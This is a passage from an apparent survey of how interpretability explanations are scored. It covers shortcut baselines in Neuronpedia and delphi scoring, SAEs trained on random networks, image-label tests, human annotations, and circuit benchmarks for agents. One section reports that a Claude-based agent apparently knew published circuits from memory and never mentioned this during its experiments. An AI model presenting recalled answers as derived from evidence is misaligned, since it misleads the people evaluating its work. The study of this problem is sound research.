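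Suppose a feature's activation is 4.0 on "Black", 0.8 on "and" and 0.5 on "white". The program marks only "Black", because the threshold is 1.2. But it gives each non-activating excerpt as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the activating excerpts, including tokens below the threshold. If that average is three, as in this example, every non-activating excerpt gets three marks. On the GPT-2 runs, non-activating excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

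Anyone who knows the number from step 2 can answer "no" to every excerpt with that many marks and "yes" to the rest. This rule uses neither the description nor the text, so it is an *explanation-free baseline*. Its balanced accuracy is 0.969, far above the language models' 0.838. The rule is right about every non-activating excerpt and wrong only about the roughly 6% of activating excerpts that have the same number of marks.

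Judges aren't given this number, so Chen also tried a rule that doesn't use it. This rule answers "yes" if an excerpt has fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt in its run, and it scored 0.905. Chen chose it after seeing the data, but it did almost as well on 500 new features (0.902, compared with 0.844 for the judges). On 27 runs for another model, Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses the number scored 0.981 and the judges 0.794. Those runs were too few to tell whether the rule without the number also beat the judges.

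Neuronpedia stores the judges' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. The order of the excerpts depends on the number of marks, and the reconstruction reproduced that order in all 2,030 stored runs that Chen checked, so it is probably right.

Another popular scoring tool, delphi, has a different flaw. It marks the same position in every non-activating excerpt but in only 4.3% of activating ones, so checking whether that position is marked is enough to score 0.978. SAEBench avoids the problem by using detection, which has no marks.

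### Shortcuts in simulation

Simulation excerpts have no marks either, but how they are chosen can still reveal part of the answer. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 excerpts to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which is on the middle token in 91.3% of activating excerpts. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732. The two language-model judges that Chen tried on a smaller set of these excerpts scored 0.478 and 0.386.

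OpenAI's simulation tests mix texts that strongly activate a neuron with random texts. A judge can therefore earn credit by recognising which texts activate the neuron, even if it can't tell which tokens do. Chen measured how much credit is available this way on 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Predicting, for every token, the true average activation of its text produces a correlation of 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. No judge knows the true averages, so 0.288 is an upper limit for predictions that don't distinguish between tokens in the same text.

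Chen separates the two kinds of credit with a formula:

score = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − p²) + r_b × η × p

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages, η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between texts, and p² is the same share for the predictions. If η² is 9% and a judge predicts the same number for every token in a text, then p is 1, the first term is zero, and the score can't exceed η, which is 0.3.

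Chen notes that credit for recognising the right texts may be deserved, because a good description might name their topic. But the total score doesn't show whether the description also identifies the right tokens.

### Whether the judges use the marks

The counting rule shows that a judge could score well without reading the description, but not that any judge did. A judge that relied on the number of marks would wrongly reject activating excerpts with the same number of marks as the non-activating ones. Neither Gemini nor Llama rejected these excerpts more often than others.

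Gemini may have used the position of the marks. It accepted activating excerpts 24 points less often when the middle token was unmarked, while for Llama the difference was about 4 points and could be chance. If these excerpts were simply harder to judge, Llama should have done worse on them too.

Chen also removed the clue by giving each non-activating excerpt the marks of an activating one. No rule based on marks alone can then score above 0.5 on average. Llama, which Chen ran again for this test, scored 0.861 with the original marks and almost the same with the new ones. Chen replaced the Gemini model, which Google had withdrawn, with Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's score improved by 2.8 points, but a quarter of its replies were unusable.

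So the marks don't seem to have inflated Llama's scores. Its score with the new marks is also better evidence for the descriptions than the same score would be with the old ones, because the best rule based on the marks alone now scores only 0.5. The text could still contain clues, such as a word that appears in most of the activating excerpts. Repeating the test with the wrong descriptions would reveal such clues.

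### Natural text and shuffled explanations

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for an explanation only if it is higher than the best explanation-free baseline on the same items, and if the judge cannot beat that baseline when given another component's explanation. The second condition is a *shuffled-explanation control*.

To see whether a judge could meet this standard, Chen built a new simulation test for 49 of the GPT-2 features. For most features, the test used ten 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text. Five contained an activating token at a random position, and the other five were chosen at random. Predicting that the middle token was active now gave a correlation of only 0.003.

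The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' activations when it was given the real explanations, and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. So the explanations contain real information about the features, and most of Jev's score came from picking out the right tokens within an excerpt. But a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activations, so either the explanations leave a lot out or Jev doesn't make full use of them.

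Jev's higher score of 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts seems to have more to do with their shorter length than with their centred activations. When Chen varied length and centring separately, short excerpts raised the score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006.

The activations themselves can also be wrong. When Chen recomputed them for Neuronpedia's excerpts, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 with the special marker that normally opens a text, but 0.082 without it. Even a good description would have failed against the activations computed without the marker.

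### Score levels and published rankings

Researchers often use these scores to compare SAEs or explainers, and a shortcut that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking. Chen found no proof that the shortcuts had changed any rankings. Jev's rankings of the 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on natural text had a rank correlation of 0.732. Its ranking on the excerpts had a lower correlation, 0.512, with a ranking by how well the middle-token rule works for each feature.

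This is weak reassurance, because nobody knows whether the test could have detected a real problem. Chen added an artificial position clue to half of 43 features, and the test detected harm in none of 200 trials. But the clue had barely changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect.

Chen also checked one published comparison, in which the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for features of a larger Gemma 2 9B SAE and 0.73 for those of a smaller one. The counting rule does 2.8 points worse on the larger SAE, so a judge that counted marks would have made the published gap smaller. With Llama as judge, removing the clue changed the gap by only 0.4 points. However, the smaller SAE scored slightly higher with either set of marks, by an amount that could be chance, so this test didn't reproduce the published ranking.

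Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is weak evidence about the explanation, but that the results don't show that published rankings are wrong. Counting marks gives a fuzzing score of 0.97, so a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds. If a paper reports that one SAE scored three points higher than another, the counting shortcut alone isn't a reason to reject the comparison, but such a small lead may still depend on how the researchers set up the test. Chen cites a study by van der Ben and colleagues in which test settings affected scores more than the type of SAE did.

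### Features from networks that learned nothing

Even a score that reflects the description may not show that the network learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and spread. In one version, they kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.

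As a control, the trained network received a new random embedding each time a token occurred, so repeated tokens had different embeddings. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged the descriptions for 100 features of each SAE. The fuzzing score was the chance that the judge rated a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks largely overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Heap and colleagues print 16 randomly chosen features for each network. These features average 0.85 for the trained network and 0.87 for the random one with trained embeddings. One feature of the random network, which responded to the ampersand, had a perfect score of 1.0.

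This perfect score is correct, because the feature does respond to ampersands. A random network turns each token into a consistent pattern of activations, which an SAE can find. Suppose each input is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists the strengths of the features. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same features with new directions. Real layers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found signs of the same effect in small random networks with non-linear steps. They leave open whether this effect fully explains the results.

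A high score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but not that training created the feature or that the network uses it. Heap and colleagues found a difference between the features that the average scores did not show. In every layer of the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some still had accurate descriptions. One that responded to numbers used as identifiers scored 0.957.

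The control also helps answer Chen's question about whether judges use the marks. If Llama had been getting the answers from the marks alone, the control's features should have scored well too.

Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, whose description scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. In their own Pythia experiments, the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because rare words tend to have distinct meanings, while a useful chess concept needn't be rare. They leave open whether SAEs learn more from trained networks, and claim only that an average description score can't show it.

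### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. They compared a normal SAE with three restricted ones:

- The *frozen decoder* kept its random starting directions, while the encoder learned as usual.
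- The *soft-frozen decoder* could adjust its directions, but the cosine between each one and its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above.
- The *frozen encoder* kept its random weights, so training could change only the directions and the threshold at which each feature became active.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each SAE from their strongest examples. A separate copy then used each description to judge whether the feature activated on each of 100 texts, half of which did activate it. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.87 for the soft-frozen one (0.88 elsewhere in the paper). With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

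The table shows three other tests for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The classification test finds the single feature that best indicates a property, such as whether a review is positive, and measures that feature's accuracy. The editing test changes the features to alter one fact. For example, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

| SAE | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
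|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match normal SAEs, so these tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. But their main results use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matched the normal SAE on all of them. The normal SAE was also significantly better in 21 of 30 classification comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

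The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature that is at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, the cosine between two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions is typically about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of lining up fully with a given feature, but it can still align substantially with one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the classification score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. This result supports their conclusion better, although a cosine of about 0.3 with a real feature is still possible under the tighter limit.

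The frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison for description scores, because a description predicts when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. Most of its features score low, which suggests that the scores depend on what the SAE has learned. But the soft-frozen result shows that an SAE can average 0.87 without directions that closely match the network's features. A high score is therefore not much evidence in favour of a new type of SAE unless the SAE clearly beats these baselines.

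### When the explainer and the image generator share a concept

Image tests rely on models for more of the work than text tests do. Bouanani and colleagues label and test a neuron as follows:

1. A vision-language model sees pictures that strongly activate the neuron, next to similar pictures that don't, and suggests labels.
2. CLIP chooses the label that best fits the activating pictures, after a correction for what they share with the others.
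3. An image generator draws pictures of the chosen label for the test.

CLIP also finds the similar pictures for the first step. The method extends SemanticLens, introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), which uses CLIP as a "semantic expert". Models of this kind learn from captioned pictures, so the explainer, CLIP and the generator may all associate the same things with a word.

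Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to spiderwebs but may get the label "spider", because the two often appear together. If the generator also tends to draw spiders in webs, its pictures will activate the neuron and the wrong label will get a high score. Comparing these pictures with random ones won't reveal the mistake, because few random pictures contain webs. The high score shows only that something in the generator's pictures of spiders activates the neuron.

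The test does catch mistakes that the generator doesn't share. Another neuron in the same paper responds to cartons, and an explainer might call it a "cat" neuron because many of the photographs show cats in cartons. A generator asked for cats will probably draw most of them without cartons, so the neuron will respond weakly and the label will score badly.

A correct label can also score poorly if the image generator depicts the concept badly or in a style absent from the network's training data. Dreyer and colleagues use real images to describe neurons because synthetic ones often differ from that data.

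Bouanani and colleagues include a third score that doesn't use an image generator. SigLIP rates how well the label fits each of a set of real photographs, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the neuron's activations. Using real photographs avoids the problem of badly drawn pictures, but shared associations can still affect the score, since SigLIP may also rate a photograph of an empty web as a good match for "spider".

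A better test for the spider label would use pictures of webs without spiders and spiders without webs. Bouanani and colleagues already use such contrasts to write labels, but their AUC test compares the generated pictures with random ones. Someone would also have to check the pictures, because a generator asked for a spider without a web may draw the web anyway. Most people could check pictures of spiders, but Bouanani and colleagues also label neurons in a skin-lesion classifier, and checking those pictures would take a dermatologist.

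## Human explanations as the alternative

One alternative to unreliable model judges is to have people study real neurons and describe what each one does, with their descriptions serving as the correct answers. Researchers have tried this with neurons in image networks and with circuits in language models.

### One word for every neuron

MILANNOTATIONS, the collection that supplied the concepts for MAIA's artificial neurons, contains descriptions of 20,000 real neurons, each written up by three people. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used some of these descriptions as reference answers for three automatic methods:

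- MILAN learned to imitate human descriptions of neurons.
- CLIP-Dissect picks a word from a fixed list, using CLIP to estimate which word best matches the neuron's activations.
- Describe-and-Dissect, their own method, captions the pictures that activate a neuron most and has GPT-3.5 summarise the captions into several candidate descriptions. It then generates pictures of each candidate and chooses between the candidates mainly by how strongly their pictures activate the neuron.

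Bai and colleagues tested 103 neurons in the classifier ResNet-152, using only neurons that at least two of the three people had described similarly. They scored each method by how similar its text was to the human texts, using three standard measures. They also tried giving every neuron the same label, "depictions".

| Similarity measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "Depictions" | Between the people |
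|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| MPNet | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

"Depictions" had the highest average of any automatic label on all three measures, although Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher on two of them in the last of the four layers tested. Like Chen's rule that only counts marks, the label uses no information about the neuron, so a score below it doesn't show that a method captures anything about the neuron.

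Bai and colleagues blame noise in the descriptions and disagreement between the people who wrote them. On two of the three measures, "depictions" was closer to the human descriptions than those descriptions were to each other. These measures turn texts into lists of numbers and compare their directions, so a vague label can score higher than a specific one. For example, if three people's descriptions point at right angles to each other, a method that exactly matches one of them gets similarities of 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. A label that points midway between all three gets 0.58 with each.

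The similarity measures may also be part of the problem, but they worked better when the correct answers were clear. In the final layer of another classifier, each neuron stands for a class with a known name. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.459 on MPNet for that layer and MILAN scored 0.279, a much larger gap. This suggests that the human descriptions are a large part of the problem, although Bai and colleagues don't report how "depictions" would have scored on that layer.

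### Published circuits as the answer key

Paid annotators produced MILANNOTATIONS by looking at pictures. Researchers who publish a circuit run experiments on its components, so their explanations should be better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), tests whether these explanations are good enough to serve as reference answers. Some of its authors also worked on MAIA and FIND.

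They collected six published circuits of 8 to 64 components each. The original researchers had grouped the components by role. Two circuits identify who receives something in a sentence. Given "When Anna and Tom met, Tom handed the book to", the model should continue with "Anna". One group of attention heads, the *name movers*, copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 studied the components one at a time. It could check which words a head attended to, translate the head's output into words with the logit lens, or replace that output with one from a different sentence. On average, it made 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped the components by role, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

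The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, though seldom perfectly. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons not to take these matches or mismatches at face value.

#### Doubtful labels

Some published labels don't fit their components well. Other researchers had described one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, which passes on information from the word (or piece of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this behavior, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

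The label may still be right. The original researchers were describing the head's role in one task, and 42% is far higher than random attention over a long text would produce. But an explainer would also have good grounds for reporting a less regular pattern, and GPT-5 would mark that answer wrong.

The circuit that tracks which object is in which box has a similar problem on a larger scale. Researchers had labelled 40 heads in a Llama model as "value fetchers", meaning that they find the right object and copy it to the end of the text. But 28 of the 40 attended most to the right object in fewer than half of 500 examples. One head attended most to it in 90% of the examples, and another in only 2%. The label may fairly summarize what the heads do together, but it doesn't describe individual heads well enough to serve as the correct answer for each one in a benchmark.

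#### Answers from memory

The agent may also have memorized the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the recipient circuit in GPT-2, it listed the heads by number without running any experiments. The answer they printed places 16 of the circuit's 18 heads in the same groups as the published circuit, and wrongly adds two heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

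This would have been easy to miss, because during the experiments Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes in its explanations. Claude did not recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, but when asked how such a circuit might work, it described steps much like the published ones. Few circuits have been studied well, and all of them are for simple tasks, so an informed guess can get much of an explanation right.

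To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results of its experiments with randomly shuffled copies:

noised result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on the recipient circuit changed little at first and fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. Claude therefore wasn't simply reciting the published circuit, since noise wouldn't have affected a recited answer.

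The good results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the recipient's name. At α = 0.5, the name keeps about 40%, and some random word also gets about 40%. The random word changes from sentence to sentence while the recipient always stands out, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. Someone who remembered the circuit could find it more easily. Claude's instructions also told it to rely only on experimental results, so it may have used its memory when the evidence roughly agreed and ignored it when the evidence didn't.

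#### Checking the research as well as the answer

Comparing final explanations also gives an agent no credit for good research. Claude often tested its ideas on new sentences, for example by replacing the people with companies. The simpler system couldn't do this, yet the two scored about the same.

One alternative is to check how a researcher reached a conclusion. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research, compares the results with the written claims, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or models. They tried it on 30 projects, 10 by human researchers and 20 by AI agents. It found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had found, and 51 that they had missed. Over 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility. The agent's verdicts agreed with the experts'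 more than 80% of the time, but much less often when it couldn't run the code.

Only one expert, who was also an author, checked each project, so "missed by people" here means missed by one person. Rerunning code can expose an unsupported explanation, but code that runs perfectly can still support a wrong explanation if the experiment was badly chosen.

### Swapping attention heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the model's output.

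A head has two parts. Its *KQ circuit* determines which words it attends to, and its *OV circuit* determines what information it passes on from them. Haklay and colleagues swap the KQ circuits of two heads, measure how much the model's predictions for the next word change, and then do the same with the OV circuits. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the two changes:

distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

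The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if they are identical and at most 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Suppose the model originally gives "Anna" a probability of 90% and "Tom" 10%, and swapping the KQ circuits changes both to 50%. The JSD is then 0.15, and its square root is 0.38. If swapping the OV circuits changes nothing, the distance between the heads is (0.38 + 0)/2, or 0.19.

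Haklay and colleagues measured these distances on 40 examples per task and used them to judge how well researchers or agents had grouped the heads. For each head, they took its average distance a to the rest of its own group and its average distance b to the nearest other group:

silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

The score is positive if a head is closer to its own group than to any other. The table gives the averages for five of the circuits. In the sixth, all the attention heads have the same published role, so there is no other group to compare them with.

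| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random groups on every circuit, so they capture something real even where individual labels are doubtful. They also beat the agent's average on every circuit, though only barely on the one for the colours of objects. The agent's best runs beat the published groups on three circuits, but scores vary so much between runs that picking the best of many will produce some high scores by luck.

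On four of the five circuits, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the published ones, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. On the Pythia circuit, the correlation was only 0.03. Even a high correlation would be awkward evidence for the test, because it is measured against the published groups, the standard that the test is supposed to replace.

Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and acknowledge it doesn't solve all the problems they found. It covers only attention heads, and it checks whether heads belong together, not whether anyone has described them correctly. If an agent correctly grouped all the name movers but described them as punctuation detectors, its score wouldn't drop. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look similar, even if their functions differed, because swapping them would change little.

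### Asking people about pictures

People can help evaluate an explanation without working out what a neuron does. In the simplest version, they look at the pictures that activate a neuron most and rate a ready-made description. Bai and colleagues ran such a study on two image classifiers, showing raters ten pictures and four descriptions per neuron. On ResNet-50, descriptions from Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for the older Network Dissection. Raters chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best about half the time.

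About a quarter of the responses were unusable because the rater chose as best a description they hadn't given their highest score. A more basic weakness is that the study shows only whether a description fits ten pictures. Oikarinen and Weng found that, in the same network, pictures like these account for well under 1% of a neuron's total effect.

In the final version of the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), raters instead see a description and 15 pictures, and select the pictures that contain the described concept. They never see the neuron's activations. A program then calculates the correlation between their answers and the activations across the whole range, including pictures that hardly activate the neuron.

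#### Fewer pictures and fewer raters

Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of 180 pictures would often contain no examples. The researchers therefore use SigLIP to find the most informative pictures, as in the earlier version. They then weight the answers to undo the effect of this selection, a technique called *importance sampling*. A picture with 100 times the usual chance of selection counts for a hundredth as much. They choose one picture in five without using SigLIP, in case it misses relevant pictures.

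The raters are also unreliable. The final version estimates that they are wrong 23% of the time, up from 13% in the earlier version. Instead of taking a majority vote, the researchers use Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a starting guess:

odds that the concept is present = starting odds × (0.77 ÷ 0.23)^(yes votes − no votes)

With a starting guess of 5%, two yes votes and one no vote give only a 15% probability that the concept is present, while a majority vote would count it as present. The starting guess can be the same for every picture or come from SigLIP. If SigLIP's starting guess for this picture were 50%, the same three votes would give 77%.

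Oikarinen and colleagues report that importance sampling cuts the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13 and the Bayesian method cuts the number of ratings per picture by a factor of about 3, together making the study about 40 times cheaper. In the earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the cost would fall from $108,000 to $720. For the final version, they collected three times as many ratings, with three raters for each of 180 pictures, and estimated a fall from about $90,000 to $2,160.

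#### Which method won

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. INVERT, like CLIP-Dissect, chooses from a list of concepts. The table shows the average correlation across both networks for each kind of starting guess.

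| Method | Starting guess from SigLIP | Same starting guess for all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations ranked first with or without SigLIP's guesses, but without them its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank from 0.067 to 0.016 and was no longer statistically significant on either network. The tested version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so shared errors may account for part of the larger lead. Replication by other researchers would also be useful, since members of the same research group developed both top methods.

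A further test that does not rely on the raters also supports the ranking. Researchers looked for the neuron whose description best matched a new category, such as a type of vehicle, and measured how well that neuron recognised the category. Linear Explanations found the best neurons on all three image collections, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect on one of them was negligible.

Describe-and-Dissect had a clear lead when raters saw only the top ten pictures, but it lost that lead when the question changed. On ResNet-50, it was about level with CLIP-Dissect when SigLIP supplied no guesses and behind when it did. The two studies didn't use exactly the same networks, layers and versions of the methods, but Oikarinen and colleagues plausibly suggest that methods focused on the strongest activations, including MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, often produce descriptions too specific to fit the weaker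 ones. They think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

#### Rating compared with writing

The evidence favours asking people to rate explanations rather than write the correct one. When three people described the same neuron, their descriptions often differed so much that a meaningless word matched them better than any real method did. Raters also make many mistakes, but researchers can measure the error rate on pictures with known labels and allow for it. Linear Explanations came first whether the researchers combined ratings by majority vote or by either Bayesian method. The comparison is indirect, because none of these studies had the same people do both tasks for the same neurons.

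Human ratings are not always better than a model's. In a trial on ten neurons with known concepts, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, and the main study collected only 540. With 540 ratings, combining them with SigLIP worked better than using either alone. But the trial used clear-cut ImageNet categories, which SigLIP probably recognises unusually well, so it may overstate SigLIP's reliability on neurons with less familiar concepts.

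Ratings of this kind work only if an untrained rater can see whether the concept is present. Such a rater can find the lizards in 15 pictures, but could not judge whether an attention head passes a recipient's name to the end of a sentence. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that paid raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expertise. Their study covers only late layers of image classifiers, and it tests what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the network's output.

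## Checking whether a benchmark represents real networks

Researchers can't always replace artificial neurons and model judges with human ratings, so they need to know how far to trust these substitutes. They can check whether the reference answers are right, whether the artificial components behave like real ones, and whether better scores lead to better results in practice.

### Auditing the reference model against people

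To check a reference model, researchers draw a random sample of its answers, ask people the same questions without showing them those answers, and count the disagreements. With 400 answers and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the systems being tested produce the test items themselves, as image generators do, researchers need a separate sample for each system.

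The benchmark is too crude to compare two methods if their scores differ by less than twice the reference model's error rate, because errors that a method shares with the reference model could explain the whole gap. It is also too crude to compare two image generators if the detector's error differs between them by more than their scores do.

An artificial neuron's label needs to be checked. People can list inputs that fit the label and inputs that don't, and researchers can measure how the neuron responds to both. The label fails if it predicts those responses poorly, or if another description predicts new responses clearly better.

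Even a perfect audit shows only that the answer key is right. An artificial neuron built from a dog detector that makes no mistakes might still be nothing like the neurons in a trained network.

### Replacing the reference model

Researchers can also swap the reference model for an unrelated one and rank the methods again. In camera re-localisation, such a swap moved one method from last place to first. For MAIA's artificial neurons, researchers would rebuild each neuron with a different detector and test the same explainers. If MAIA beat MILAN only on neurons built with Grounding DINO, its lead would reflect the choice of detector more than the quality of the explainers.

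The benchmark fails if methods change rank by more than chance would explain. A single rank correlation can hide such changes. If the top two of ten methods swap places, the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.99, even though a different method now ranks first.

Two language models trained on similar text make a poor test because they often make the same mistakes. Agreement between two references is therefore more convincing the more the references differ. Disagreement is easier to interpret, since at least one ranking must be wrong, but researchers can't tell which one from the disagreement alone.

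### Matching activation statistics

Researchers can directly compare artificial and real components on measures such as how often a neuron is active, how strong its typical response is, or how a layer's weights are distributed. A sensible threshold is the difference between two ordinary networks trained on the same task. An artificial network fails this check if it differs from both by much more than they differ from each other.

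MAIA's artificial neurons would fail a comparison with real neurons, because the detector's cut-off removes the weak responses that make up much of a real neuron's activity. InterpBench's networks did well on the one comparison of weights that Gupta and colleagues showed, while compiled networks did badly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the average length of SynthSAEBench's 768-dimensional activation vectors to 28, with a standard deviation of 5. These values match one layer of the language model Pythia-160M.

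A match of this kind is weak evidence that the benchmark represents real networks. Replacing all 16,384 of SynthSAEBench's feature directions with other random ones would change every entry in the answer key but hardly change the average length. Nobody can measure the properties that matter most for SAEs, such as the number of features and how much they overlap, in a real model, so the benchmark can't be matched to real models on those properties.

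### Checking that known phenomena reappear

Methods should show the same characteristic behavior on a realistic benchmark as they do on real networks. SynthSAEBench passed this check for several patterns. For example, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features well despite poor reconstruction. The benchmark would have failed if a well-established pattern had been missing or reversed.

The check is more convincing when researchers find a behaviour on the benchmark first and then look for it in a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discovered on synthetic data that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between features. Finding the same behaviour in a language model would be strong evidence for the benchmark, but that would be hard because researchers can't adjust a language model's superposition or look up its true features.

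Very different data can produce the same few patterns, so a benchmark may match real networks on those patterns and still lack something important. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns", meaning phenomena in real networks that nobody has thought to include in the benchmark.

### Comparing rankings on artificial and real components

People mostly use benchmarks to choose between methods, so the most direct check is to run the same methods on artificial and real components and compare the rankings. The benchmark fails if a clear lead on the artificial components disappears or reverses on the real ones. The check needs more than a few methods, because two unrelated rankings of three methods would match one time in six.

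#### MAIA and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA, MILAN and human experts on artificial and real neurons. MAIA and the experts scored nearly the same on the artificial neurons. The real neurons were 100 each from ResNet-152, DINO (a vision transformer trained without labels) and CLIP's image network.

Two tests used the real neurons. In one, the researchers generated pictures that fitted each description and measured the neurons' average activation. In the other, people read a description and tried to pick which of four sets of real photographs strongly activated the neuron. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

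| Network | Activation: MILAN | Activation: MAIA | Activation: experts | Right set: MILAN | Right set: MAIA | Right set: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

By average activation, the experts are clearly ahead of MAIA in ResNet-152, level with it in DINO and slightly behind it in CLIP. The DINO figure for experts is probably a mistake, because the paper's results for each layer average to about 2.75, which would put the experts well ahead in DINO too.

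This evidence only suggests that the artificial neurons hide a real difference. The experts described about 25 of the 100 neurons in each network, while MAIA's averages cover all 100. The measures also differ, because raters compared descriptions of artificial neurons with a label, while the test on real neurons used activations. Li and colleagues avoided the second problem with SAIA by planning to use the same measure for both artificial and pretrained models, which was how well a description predicts high and low scores.

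Raw averages also give more weight to neurons with large activations. When Rott Shaham and colleagues divided each neuron's activation by a high value typical of that neuron, the experts' lead in ResNet-152 grew (2.34 against 1.63). But in CLIP the experts, at 1.40, fell behind both MAIA (1.90) and MILAN (1.53).

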